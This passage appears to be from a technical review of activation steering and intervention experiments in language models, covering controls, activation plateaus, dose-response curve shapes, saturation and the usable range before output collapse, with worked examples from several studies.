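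Huang selected the five heads with the largest effects on 100 examples and tested them on 100 others. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which multiplies its probability by about 0.66. The mean effect was 0.029 nats for 1,000 random sets of five heads, and 0.051 for another 1,000 sets drawn from the other heads in the same layers as the selected ones. This layer-matched control matters because four of the five selected heads are in the first two layers, where damage could affect all later layers. No control set in either group had an effect as large as that of the selected heads, giving p = (0 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.001, for each comparison.

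The evidence did not support the claim that the heads are specific to copying. Huang subtracted the effect on addition from the effect on copying and got 0.139 nats, so removing a head also worsened addition by about 0.27 nats. Accuracy on addition could not have shown this because it was already zero. The difference was only weakly distinguishable from the difference for random heads (p = 0.078). In a larger run that Huang had committed to in advance, with 500 examples per task, it shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274).

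In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the misplaced hook was just as misleading (r = 0.001), and removing the selected heads again had a larger effect than either control. The specificity test succeeded in this model (p = 0.001). For GPT-2, the evidence supports a real effect on copying but not a dedicated role in it. Huang tested only complete removal, so the study measures the response at a single dose.

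### Checking the hook

The simplest check is to set the dose to zero and confirm that nothing changes. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) verified before any analysis that a scale of 1 and a coefficient of 0 left every logit identical to the last bit. Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, used four versions of this test, including replacing an activation with a saved copy of itself. Shan also repeated the main experiment with a second software library and got the same 12 effect estimates.

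A zero-dose check would not have caught the misplaced hook in Huang's study, because a hook in the wrong place also does nothing at dose zero. It also would not catch a hook that never takes effect. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that one model calls the parts of each layer directly and bypasses the code that normally wraps them. A hook on the wrapper therefore changes nothing the model uses, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude from the flat curve that the component has no causal role.

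An experiment also needs a check at a nonzero dose. Huang's tests confirm that the hook zeroes the requested head and leaves the others unchanged. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) confirmed that the intervention's effects grew with its strength and reached the logits.

The unsteered baseline can also be wrong. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) lists bugs in its own test software, one of which let the model keep generating past the end of its turn. This lowered the baseline score and would have made every intervention look better than it was. Another bug left part of the model's attention weights unfilled, so different prompts produced identical activations. A simple test comparing activations across prompts exposed it.

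### Random and shuffled directions

Any sufficiently large push changes the output somehow, so a steering vector is usually compared with a norm-matched control, a random direction of the same length. One random direction is not enough, because it may have an effect of its own and a single draw can't show how much random directions vary. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), the single random direction lowered the measured behaviour by 6.6 percentage points at strength 16 and 7.8 at strength 32. The vector under study had much larger effects, from 18 to 34 points depending on sign and strength.

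Random directions are a weak control for a steering vector. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, so with thousands of dimensions nearly every random direction is almost perpendicular to the steering vector. If the steering vector has a larger effect than random directions do, that shows that direction matters, but not that this particular direction is special.

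A stricter control than a random direction is a vector computed from the same data by the same method, but with some labels shuffled. When a steering vector comes from matched pairs of texts, with and without the trait, the experimenter can swap the two texts in a random half of the pairs, so that the average difference should no longer represent the trait. Raj compared steering vectors with 20 random and 20 shuffled directions at each of 109 settings. The steering vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while the average effect of both kinds of control was close to zero. However, the steering vectors exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the random directions at 105 settings and that of the shuffled directions at only 79.

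Luo and colleagues offer an explanation for why shuffled directions can be so hard to beat. Each pair's difference has a part along the steering direction and a part that varies from pair to pair. With random signs, both parts shrink at the same rate as the number of pairs grows. Rescaling the result to full length then restores both, so the shuffled direction often points partly along the original vector or partly against it. The standard deviation of its cosine with the original is approximately

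A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖),

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the steering direction at length 1, and rms is the root mean square over pairs. Using more pairs does not reduce A.

For a vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58, compared with 0.014 for random directions. A quarter of the 320 shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the vector. Four had a larger effect than the vector, and all four had cosines above 0.8. The vector therefore failed this comparison at the study's strict threshold, but largely because some of the controls were nearly identical to it.

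The same data limit what we can conclude from the vector outperforming random directions. At equal KL divergence on unrelated prompts, random directions had 26% of the vector's effect, and directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the vector had 73%, so many other directions would have produced most of its effect. Reversing the vector reversed the effect, from +4.2 to −3.9, which general disruption would not explain. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines of the shuffled directions alongside the result, which requires no further runs of the model.

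Controls can also hold other properties fixed. *FearCaut-Qwen* compares its selected neurons with neurons of similar activation size from the same layers. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) draws random directions that follow the natural variation of the activations, to test whether any typical direction would move the output.

### Selecting on one dataset and testing on another

If an experimenter tries many heads, layers or doses and reports the best, the reported effect will be partly due to luck. Huang guards against this by separating selection from testing. Raj does too, choosing each layer and coefficient on one set of questions, freezing them, and measuring the effect on another set. The average gain was 0.125 on the first set and 0.124 on the second, so little of it was due to luck.

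Results can vary more between prompt sets when effects are near the threshold. Shan tested whether the internal change from one operation to another, such as from "next" to "previous", transfers between numbers, letters and binary strings. Of 36 candidate transfers, five passed on the first set of prompts and three passed on a second set that had been held back until then. Only one passed on both. Some candidates dropped out because the model no longer performed the underlying task well enough, so their loss doesn't show that the transfer failed.

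### Setting a minimum effect

Experimenters often require an effect to be several times as large as the control's. That rule is too lenient when the control's effect is close to zero. If a random direction moves the output by 0.02 nats, an effect of 0.06 nats would pass a threefold rule, even though it is too small to matter.

In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave models a problem together with a proposed answer, which was sometimes wrong. Some wrong answers pass a quick check. For 4 × 28 + 15 = 127, a proposal of 137 has the right last digit, while 138 does not. They found a direction at each layer that separates proposals that pass such a check from those that fail, and steered both ways along it, at up to three times the length of the activation. The response was the log-probability of the proposed answer minus that of the correct one. They called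 the change in this response between the two steering extremes the span.

A layer qualified only if its span was at least three times that of a norm-matched random direction and also at least 1.0 nats.

| Model | Layers passing the ratio and the floor | Largest span at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 18 | 4.102 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0.186 |

If the ratio had been the only criterion, seven Llama layers would have passed with movements of at most 0.13 nats. The distinction was at least as easy to read from Llama's activations as from Gemma's, so the floor prevented a false conclusion that Llama also uses it. But where to set the floor is a judgement. A few layers in Qwen3-32B failed with spans of 0.48 to 0.64 nats, which were 7 to 13 times their controls. A span of 0.64 nats nearly doubles the odds of the proposed answer, which some researchers would count as an effect.

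The opposite problem arose in Gemma-4-31B, where the control effect was far from zero. Random directions moved the output by several nats, sometimes up and sometimes down, even when they were less than 1% as long as the activation. Steering along the fitted direction in the same model gave a steady slope of 0.082 to 0.089 nats per unit over an eightfold range of doses. Kawada and Kellis left this model out of their normalised comparison because the random directions gave no stable baseline to divide by. Testing the control at a single dose could have missed the problem, so random directions need their own dose-response curve.

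## The shape of the curve: plateau, rise and saturation

Softmax alone can make a dose-response curve start flat and level off at the top, but some of the flat stretches come from the network's own processing.

### Plateaus around ordinary activations

The idea that networks absorb small disturbances came from theory. Because features have overlapping directions, each active feature also causes a little false activity along the others. To compute with such features, the network must correct these errors. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, looked for signs of this correction. They found that changing an early activation had little effect on later layers until the change reached a certain size, when the effect rose sharply. They called the flat stretch an activation plateau.

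Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) made similar measurements in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, which give an idea of the plateau's width. They moved the last token's activation in small steps, either towards another real activation or towards a random point with the same mean and covariance, and recorded how far the final layer's activation moved. Dividing the distance moved by the length of a typical activation, about 56 units, gives the relative strength η. On average, the effect grew fastest at an η of about 0.37 towards real activations and 0.47 towards random points. Heimersheim later became less confident that such a gap reveals special directions, because the better baseline introduced by Lee and Heimersheim in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* might explain much of the gap.

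On the plateau, the distance rises from the start in a shallow straight line. In the runs towards real activations, the slope of this line had changed by more than 10% at an average η of about 0.22. Plateaus were more pronounced around activations that GPT-2 produced itself than around random points or artificial sums of sparse-autoencoder features, so an experimenter who adds a second intervention to an already altered activation may start on a steeper part of the curve.

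Giglemiani and colleagues measured distances between activations because KL divergence can produce an apparent plateau. The KL curve was step-like even when they changed the activation just before the final conversion to logits, where no layers remain to correct the change. As the formula for small doses implies, KL initially grows with the square of the dose, so its curve always starts flat.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually moved an activation from its value on one prompt to its value on another. When the first prompt was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the second ended in "was in" instead, the output stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then stayed nearly constant again. When the prompts differed only in the words "mist" and "dust", the output changed almost linearly. They concluded that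 the residual stream contains stable regions, within which activations lead to similar predictions, and that similar prompts tend to share a region.

Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages, the jump was sharper in larger models and later in training. Models with random weights had almost straight curves, so training produces the plateaus. In one model, the jump was smoother when the team intervened after layer 7 than after layer 1. Most steering is done in the middle layers, so these early-layer experiments probably overstate how flat the start of an ordinary steering curve is.

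### The plateau-breaking angle

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether the plateau has a different width in the directions of features. They rotated the activation towards a chosen direction and kept its length fixed, so that only the angle changed:

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · u.

Here a is the original activation, θ is the rotation angle, and u is the unit vector along the component of the chosen direction perpendicular to a. They call this a norm-matched perturbation. Rotating the activation by 30 degrees changes its direction as much as adding a perpendicular vector with an η of 0.58.

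They rotated activations at layer 2 and measured the resulting change at the second-to-last layer. They chose a long gap because, as Shinkle and Heimersheim reported in *Activation plateaus* (2025), plateaus become more pronounced as more layers separate the intervention from the measurement. The response at each angle was the median over 30 short prompts.

The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which the response exceeds a threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared directions in pairs, and for each pair they set the threshold at half the maximum response of the less responsive direction. The plateau-breaking angle is therefore close to an EC50 for that direction, but for the more responsive one it marks a point less than halfway up the curve.

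They then rotated activations towards mixtures of the two directions. If the network corrects errors but lets features through, a pure feature should break the plateau sooner than a mixture of the same size. They modelled the response to a change v as

R = F(Σ wᵢ · |fᵢ·v|ᵖ),

where the fᵢ are the candidate features, wᵢ is the network's sensitivity to each, and F is some function that turns the sum into a response. Suppose x and y are the amounts of the two directions in a mixture, each divided by the amount that breaks the plateau alone. The plateau then breaks when xᵖ + yᵖ = 1. In an even mixture x and y are equal, so each must be 2^(−1/p), and the total length of the change is √2 times that.

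| Exponent p | Size of an even mixture that breaks the plateau (pure direction = 1) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 2.3 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.12 |
| Very large | 1.41 |

At p = 2, only the overall size of the change matters after adjusting for each direction's sensitivity. At a very large p, each feature has a separate threshold, and activity along one does not bring the other closer to its threshold.

The table below gives the results for Gemma-2-9B. Contrastive directions are differences between averages, like ordinary steering vectors. MELBO searches for directions with a large downstream effect. Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most. A random-difference direction averages the differences between randomly paired texts.

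| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

Contrastive directions had a median exponent p of 2.30, and their exponent also stayed above 2 in five other models, at other layers, and with KL divergence or cosine distance as the response. The random-difference control is the most informative because its directions share the natural variation of the activations and lack only a common concept. As the researchers rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

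The exponent p may be higher for a model's true features. In a small artificial network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions whose cosine similarity to them was about 0.8. But that network has two layers and an unusual activation function, so its numbers are a poor guide to language models.

An exponent above 2 matters to the theory because, at p = 2, a network can't have more favoured directions than dimensions. But such an exponent doesn't prove that the network corrects errors. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that plateaus could reflect a more general robustness, or a tendency to pull unusual activations back towards the region where ordinary ones lie. In preliminary work, they searched for directions with a high p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

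### Comparing features at one dose

Plateaus add to the problem of ranking features at a single dose. A feature whose plateau ends at 30 degrees will seem inert in a test at 20 degrees. If two features are compared at a dose where both are still on their plateaus, the ratio of their small responses does little to predict how they will compare at higher doses.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried a single threshold for all directions but had to abandon it, because sensitivity differed by a factor of up to about 70 when they measured the response as KL divergence. The least responsive directions never reached the threshold, while the most responsive crossed it at very small angles. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) calibrates the steering strength separately for each sparse-autoencoder feature in Llama-3.3-70B, because using one strength for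 all features turned some outputs into gibberish and steered others too weakly.

The exponent has a smaller effect on such comparisons. It describes how mixtures compare with pure directions after differences in sensitivity are removed, so it can't be used to determine which of two features is more potent. At p = 2.3, an even mixture needs a change only about 5% larger than a pure direction does. A steering vector that combines two features will therefore look slightly weaker than either feature alone at the same length, but the exponent can't explain a large difference between two vectors.

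### How token probabilities rise and fall

Beyond the plateau, the response depends on how the added vector redistributes probability among tokens. Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out this redistribution exactly for a much simplified language model. Its vocabulary is divided into separate concepts with equal numbers of tokens, and every context contains tokens from only one concept. A token's probability depends only on the context's concept and is highest when the token belongs to that concept. The model assigns each context a vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get logits, with no layers or normalisation. Training is assumed to be perfect, so the model's probabilities equal those in its training data.

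The steering vector is the usual difference of averages, here between contexts of the target concept and an equal number of other contexts. Adding α times this vector changes the probability of token z from p(z) to

p_α(z) = p(z) · e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) · e^(αM(z′)),

where M(z) is the average log-probability of z after the first group of contexts minus its average after the second. M is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for all others.

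The slope of a token's curve is

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) · (M(z) − M̄),

where M̄ is the average of M over the steered distribution. A token therefore gains probability as long as its M is above average. But steering keeps shifting probability towards tokens with high M, so the average rises too (its slope is the variance of M). Sooner or later it overtakes almost every token. Only tokens with the highest M of all keep rising, and only those with the lowest M fall throughout. All the rest rise to a peak and then decline, and tokens outside the target concept reach their peak at a lower dose than tokens within it. For some of them the peak lies at a negative dose, so they only decline when α is positive.

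Even a model with three tokens can produce this pattern. Suppose an experimenter steers towards joy, and the logits are −4 + 2α for "ecstatic", −1 + α for "happy" and 0 for "table".

| α | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "table" | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | under 0.01 | over 0.99 |

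The values of M are 2, 1 and 0. The probability of "happy" peaks at α = 2, where the average M is exactly 1. Someone tracking only that word would see a dose of 2 double its probability and a dose of 5 more than halve it, and might conclude that strong steering suppresses joy, even though the total probability of the two joy words rises at every step.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the same holds for the target concept in general. Its total probability is

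P(α) = ½ · [1 + tanh((r + ν(α))/2)],

where r is the concept's log-odds without steering, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of everything else, and ν(α) is the amount that steering adds. The tanh function is an S-shaped curve, but P is an exact sigmoid in α only if ν grows in proportion to α. The slope of ν is the average M within the concept minus the average M outside it, and both averages change with the dose. In the example, ν grows by 1.08 between doses of 0 and 1 and by 1.81 between doses of 4 and 5, because "ecstatic" gradually takes over from "happy". A standard sigmoid or Hill fit is therefore an approximation even in this idealised model.

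If a concept contains no token with the highest or lowest M, its probability goes to zero at large doses of either sign, though it can rise first. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write that the probability of such a concept returns to its unsteered value, but their formula and proof give a limit of zero.

### Why the curve levels off

In a real transformer, the simplified model's account of large doses breaks down, because the logits can't grow forever. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove this in a few steps. If an experimenter adds αv to the residual stream h, the stream after the last layer is

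h + αv + R(α),

where R(α) is everything that the later blocks add. Each block normalises its input, so its output stays within fixed bounds however large α becomes, and therefore R(α) does too. The final normalisation divides the stream by its length. Dividing both the stream and its length by α gives

(v + (h + R(α))/α) / ‖v + (h + R(α))/α‖,

which approaches v/‖v‖ as α grows, because the terms divided by α vanish. The logits approach the values that the model would compute from v alone. Nothing about the prompt remains, since h has disappeared. For large negative doses, the limit is the same with −v in place of v.

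This limit sets the upper end of the dose-response curve. The concept's final probability depends on which tokens the normalised vector favours, so the curves for two vectors representing the same concept can level off at different heights, and neither needs to reach 100%. The dose at which a curve levels off depends on both R(α) and the original activation. R(α) is bounded, but it may be many times longer than h, and the dose must then be correspondingly larger.

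In a simpler case, the experimenter adds the vector just before the final normalisation, at right angles to the activation. The component along v is then a fraction η/√(1 + η²) of the normalised result's length, which is 0.45 at an η of 0.5, 0.71 at 1, 0.89 at 2 and 0.98 at 5. The vector's contribution to each logit is proportional to this fraction, so it is nearly linear in η at first and almost constant beyond an η of about 2.

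Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, observed this kind of levelling-off in log-odds, where softmax can't be the cause. They wrote pairs of answers to the same question, one showing a trait and the other its opposite, and measured the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, steered at middle layers, this value changed roughly linearly at small doses, then bent, then flattened. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the log-odds would have kept rising.

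Xu and colleagues offer a different but compatible explanation. They suppose that ordinary activations lie near a curved surface, and that later layers decode an activation less reliably the further steering pushes it from that surface. A formula based on this idea fitted the measurements well, with an R² above 0.95 in most settings and 0.83 in the worst. The fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula has nine adjustable parameters and could follow many smooth curves. The analysis also leaves out normalisation, which would flatten the log-odds even if the explanation were wrong.

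The curve in these data starts out roughly linear, with no plateau. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, because Xu and colleagues steered much later in the network and measured a specific preference instead of the total change in an activation. A later section describes components whose response is also linear within their natural range.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked their results against eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B, by steering the models towards 12 concepts such as joy, evil, lying and mathematics.

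Across models and concepts, the probabilities of single tokens rose and then fell. For each case, the researchers plotted the eight tokens that were most probable at α = 200. Most of these had peaked at a lower dose, and a few were still rising. When the researchers steered middle and late layers, the most probable tokens usually fitted the concept, such as "laughter" for joy and "cardiovascular" for medicine. When they steered early layers, the results matched the theory only partly, and many of the top tokens were unrelated to the concept.

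The theory was less successful at predicting which tokens end up most probable. In the simplified model, these are the tokens with the highest M, but in the real models this was generally true only when the researchers steered the final layer. They also chose which tokens to examine by their probability at α = 200, so the experiment mainly tests whether peaks occur and is a much weaker test of the prediction that unrelated tokens peak first.

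To measure the concept's probability at each dose, a judge model checked whether the concept was present in 32 sampled continuations of each of 12 prompts. The curves were mostly sigmoidal, with exceptions more common at early layers, in Llama 2, and for harder concepts such as lying. The curve dipped at some doses because punctuation marks became the most probable tokens and the text degenerated before it reached the concept.

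Another dip came from the judge's errors. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the measured probability rose early, fell and rose again. The early rise came largely from texts with words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly counted as evil. Most of this rise disappeared after the researchers gave the judge examples of such near misses. Three instruction-tuned judges produced similar curves for the same texts, while a small base model gave unreliable ones.

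The original judge accepted any word linked to the concept, even in incoherent text. The flat top of these curves can therefore include a lot of nonsense, so it doesn't show that the model is still usable at those doses. The next section covers where collapse begins, including the threshold for single neurons.

Sampling can also create a false plateau at the low end. If steering raises a concept's chance of appearing in a continuation tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, a sample of 384 continuations will most likely contain no examples either before or after steering. The underlying token probabilities would show the change.

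Other responses rise and fall because they need both a strong dose and a model that still works. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* examines cases where Llama-3.3-70B drifts off topic under steering, then starts again and gives a better answer. The study tested ten steering strengths around each feature's calibrated threshold. Successful corrections peaked slightly below the threshold, at 1.0% of responses. Under weaker steering the model had little to correct, and under stronger steering it couldn't produce a coherent correction. A sigmoid is the wrong curve for a response that rises and then falls, and an EC50 would have no clear meaning.

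### Whether steering always harms performance

Cross-entropy is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next in a text, so a lower value means better prediction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, near α = 0, steering raises it by approximately

½ · κ · α²,

where κ is the variance of M under the model's predictions, averaged over contexts. A variance can't be negative, so the curve is a U with its lowest point at zero. Doubling a small dose quadruples the harm. They conclude that steering "necessarily degrades global performance".

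That conclusion depends on the assumption of perfect training. The slope of cross-entropy at dose zero is the average M that the model predicts minus the average M of the tokens that really follow. A perfectly trained model scored on its own training data has no such difference. For any other model or text, the difference g will usually not be exactly zero, and the change becomes

g · α + ½ · κ · α².

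If g is negative, the text contains more of the tokens that the vector promotes than the model predicts, so a small positive dose improves prediction. If g is positive, a small negative dose improves it. The dose −g/κ lowers cross-entropy the most, by g²/(2κ).

The gain is tiny when the model already fits the text well. With g = −0.02 and κ = 0.4, the best dose is 0.05 and lowers the loss by 0.0005 nats, while a dose of 1 would raise it by 0.18 nats. If the text instead comes from a specialised field and the model assigns too little probability to its vocabulary, so that g = −0.4 with the same κ, the best dose is 1 and lowers the loss by 0.2 nats.

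The measurements fit a weaker version of the claim. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of general web text had the predicted U shape around a dose of zero in all the models, and it levelled off at large doses, as it must once the output no longer depends on the prompt. Web text is similar to what these models were trained on, so g should be small, and a minimum slightly to one side of zero would be hard to see. Xu and colleagues likewise found that their measure of task competence, the combined probability of the two matched answers, generally peaked near a dose of zero, although the formula they fitted allows the peak to lie elsewhere.

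Taimeskhanov and colleagues also report that steering towards evil lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. There is no obvious reason for that direction to help with such questions, so the result doesn't rule out gains from other vectors on other tasks. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, for example, adding disease directions raised the probability of the correct answer. The theory supports the claim that a well-trained model has little to gain from steering on ordinary text, and that the harm grows faster than the dose at first.

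## The usable range between first effect and collapse

At high doses a steered model's output collapses, meaning that it repeats one phrase endlessly or becomes nonsense. The usable range runs from the trigger, which is the lowest dose that produces the intended behaviour, up to the dose where the output collapses. If the output collapses before the dose reaches the trigger, no dose produces the intended behaviour in coherent text.

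The experimenter sets both ends of the range by deciding how many prompts must show the behaviour and how bad the text may get. Some researchers set the upper end well before collapse. Anthropic, for instance, described a "sweet spot" of steering factors from −5 to 5, within which steering did not significantly affect the model's capabilities. Steering can damage capabilities while the text stays fluent, as the next section explains.

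One automatic test for collapse takes every pair of adjacent words in a reply and divides the number of different pairs by the total. A 100-word reply that repeats a three-word phrase has 99 pairs but only three different ones, so it scores 0.03. *Leverage Is Not Reach* counts anything below 0.30 as collapse. The test takes little compute, but it makes mistakes. Fluent text also reuses common pairs, so the test wrongly classified long replies, beyond about 128 tokens, as collapsed. It also misses nonsense that doesn't repeat, since a string of random words would score close to 1.

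### The control window of a single neuron

Hongliang Liu, who wrote *Leverage Is Not Reach*, calls the usable range a control window and tries to predict where it lies. The study steers with single neurons in the feed-forward block, each of which adds some multiple t of a fixed vector v to the residual stream h. Liu defines a budget,

B = ‖h‖ / ‖v‖,

which is the dose at which the added vector is as long as the activation. The dose in units of the budget is g = t/B, which is the relative strength η under another name. Because v is nearly perpendicular to h, the earlier formula for the cosine between the steered activation and v reduces to

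alignment = g / √(1 + g²).

In six models, the measured alignment matched this formula to two decimal places. That confirms the geometry, but the formula doesn't predict at what alignment the text changes.

Liu expresses both ends of the range as alignments and calls the upper one the ceiling. If the output collapses at g = 1.4, the ceiling is 1.4/√(1 + 1.4²) = 0.81. A behaviour triggered at an alignment of 0.3 needs a g of about 0.31, so g can increase more than fourfold from there before the output collapses. Gemma-3-4B collapses at an average g of 0.31, which gives a ceiling of 0.30, so the same behaviour would have almost no usable range in that model.

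Two kinds of neuron show the range clearly. One neuron in Qwen3-4B switches the output from English to Chinese. Other neurons make a model multiply when the prompt asks it to add. An experimenter can score this second effect by checking whether the answer is the sum or the product.

| Behaviour | Model | Trigger | Ceiling | Usable g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | Qwen3-4B | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.34 to 1.55 |
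| Addition to multiplication | Qwen3.5-2B | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.33 to 1.55 |
| Addition to multiplication | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3–0.4 | 0.84 | 0.3–0.4 to 1.55 |

Refusal tends to change more gradually with dose and to have a narrower usable range.

The trigger also depends on how much text the experimenter reads. With the language neuron, Chinese appeared at the first generated token at an alignment of 0.28. At 0.20 it took 96 tokens to appear, and below about 0.18 it didn't appear at all. The arithmetic neuron in Llama didn't change the answer within the first six tokens at any of 13 doses. The product first appeared at the eighth token, and a stronger dose didn't make it appear sooner. A test that scored only the next token would overestimate the trigger for Chinese and miss the arithmetic neuron's effect.

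These effects depend on which neuron is changed. For each of the two neurons, Liu tested ten random neurons from the same layer, matched for budget, and none produced the behaviour at any dose. The model's text stayed coherent in these tests, with correct sums and fluent English.

### How well the framework predicts the range

The rule that the trigger must lie below the ceiling is close to a definition of coherent control, as Liu acknowledges. It becomes a scientific claim only if an experimenter can predict both the trigger and the ceiling before trying any doses.

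The upper end of the range is more predictable than the lower end. Liu steered with 24 random neurons in each of six models and later added two more models. In seven of the eight, the average g at collapse was between 1.37 and 1.79. Individual neurons varied more, with a standard deviation of about a third of the mean in most models.

Gemma is the exception, probably because nearly all of its activation's length lies in one dimension. The participation ratio, a rough count of the dimensions that carry a vector's length, is 1.1 for Gemma and between 5 and 184 for the others. By the usual formula, a ratio of 1.1 means that one entry holds about 95% of the squared length, so the other entries together are about 22% as long as the whole vector. An added vector with g = 0.31 is about 1.4 times as long as that remainder, which is close to the multiple at which other models collapse. This explanation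 is plausible, but Gemma is the only such case. The correlation between participation ratio and collapse point was 0.67, which is not statistically significant with only eight models.

Liu then committed to predictions for 15 neurons not used to develop the framework. The predicted ceiling was off by 0.14 on average, or by about 0.07 for neurons in the first 80% of layers. These small errors in alignment can mean large errors in the predicted collapse point. For example, a predicted ceiling of 0.82 puts collapse at g = 1.43. If the true ceiling were 0.14 lower, collapse would come at g = 0.93, and if it were 0.14 higher, at g = 3.4.

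Whether a neuron has a usable range at all is the more useful prediction, and the framework got it right for 11 of the 15 neurons, only one more than guessing "yes" every time would have. The framework's weak point is the trigger, which Liu can estimate only from the type of behaviour and has to measure in practice. An attempt to predict the trigger from the response to very small doses failed.

In two of the wrong predictions, the neuron was so close to the end of the network that the behaviour never responded, presumably because too few layers remained to act on the change. In another, the neuron had looked merely destructive at a single large fixed dose, but smaller doses revealed a usable range. A fourth neuron had a weak effect that fell just short of the required level. Separately, one neuron seemed to collapse before its trigger, but Liu had measured the collapse with one sign of the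 dose and the behaviour with the opposite sign, so the two measurements came from different interventions.

Gemma presents a further obstacle because it normalises the feed-forward block's output before adding it to the stream. As a result, forcing a neuron to larger values never raised the alignment above 0.19, and the text stayed coherent. Adding the same vector directly to the stream raised the alignment to about 0.9. An experimenter who only set the neuron's value would see a flat curve with no collapse and might conclude that the direction has no effect.

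### Why gradient scores missed the controlling neurons

Many studies rank neurons by a gradient score, which estimates how much a tiny change in each neuron would alter the output. This is in effect the slope of the dose-response curve at dose zero. Liu found that this slope was a poor guide to which neurons could control the output. The language neuron was in the bottom few per cent by gradient score, yet it switched the language for all 12 test prompts. The arithmetic neuron in Llama ranked last in a pool of 61. In Qwen2.5-3B, the 20 neurons with the highest scores included none of four known controllers, while a filter based on Liu's framework selected 19 neurons, including all four.

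Liu gives two reasons. First, the score grows with the length of v, so neurons with long vectors score higher, and these neurons also use up the budget fastest. Second, the controlling neurons push the activation in directions that barely affect the output at first, and their effect develops only as later layers and tokens build on the change. The second reason fits the plateaus described in the previous section.

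The four-to-none result probably overstates the advantage, since Liu had found most of the study's controllers with a related screening method. The gradient also covered only the next token, so it could hardly detect an arithmetic switch that takes eight tokens to appear. Gradients computed over a longer stretch of text, or averaged over a range of doses, might do better.

### Collapse with steering vectors and features

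Liu expects the same rule to apply to steering vectors and sparse-autoencoder features, but did not test either. Experiments with one sparse-autoencoder feature suggest that the single-neuron ceilings are too high for features.

In May 2024, Anthropic briefly released Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet steered to keep mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. A later attempt at something similar used an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a feature for the Eiffel Tower at layer 15. A judge model gave each reply three separate ratings from 0 to 2, for bringing in the tower, following the instruction, and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

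The best steering strength was about half the typical length of the activation, or roughly twice the feature's highest value on ordinary text. The usable range around it was narrow and depended on the prompt. When asked who it was, the model described itself as a large metal structure at a coefficient of 8 and produced gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11. No single coefficient suited both prompts. Even at the best strength, the steered model's overall score on 400 prompts was 0.44, compared with 1.67 for an unsteered model told to mention the tower.

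Clamping the feature brought the tower into more replies than adding its vector did, without making them less fluent. This may be because text about the tower already activates the feature, so adding a fixed amount overshoots, while clamping holds the feature at the same value throughout. However, clamping was less effective than addition in an earlier benchmark on Gemma models, and a test of one feature in one model isn't enough to show which method is generally better.

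Sampling settings also affect where collapse begins. Lowering the temperature, which concentrates sampling on the most probable tokens, and penalising tokens already used made the steered text more fluent at the same strength. A repetition penalty will also improve the score on any test that detects collapse by counting repeats, even if the text makes no more sense.

At layer 15 of this model, a coefficient of 11 is a relative strength of roughly 0.7. With Liu's random neurons, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at an average relative strength of 1.46, about twice as high. The criteria for collapse differ, which may explain part of the gap. Later layers may also respond more strongly along a feature's direction than along a random neuron's, so a vector of the same length would do more damage.

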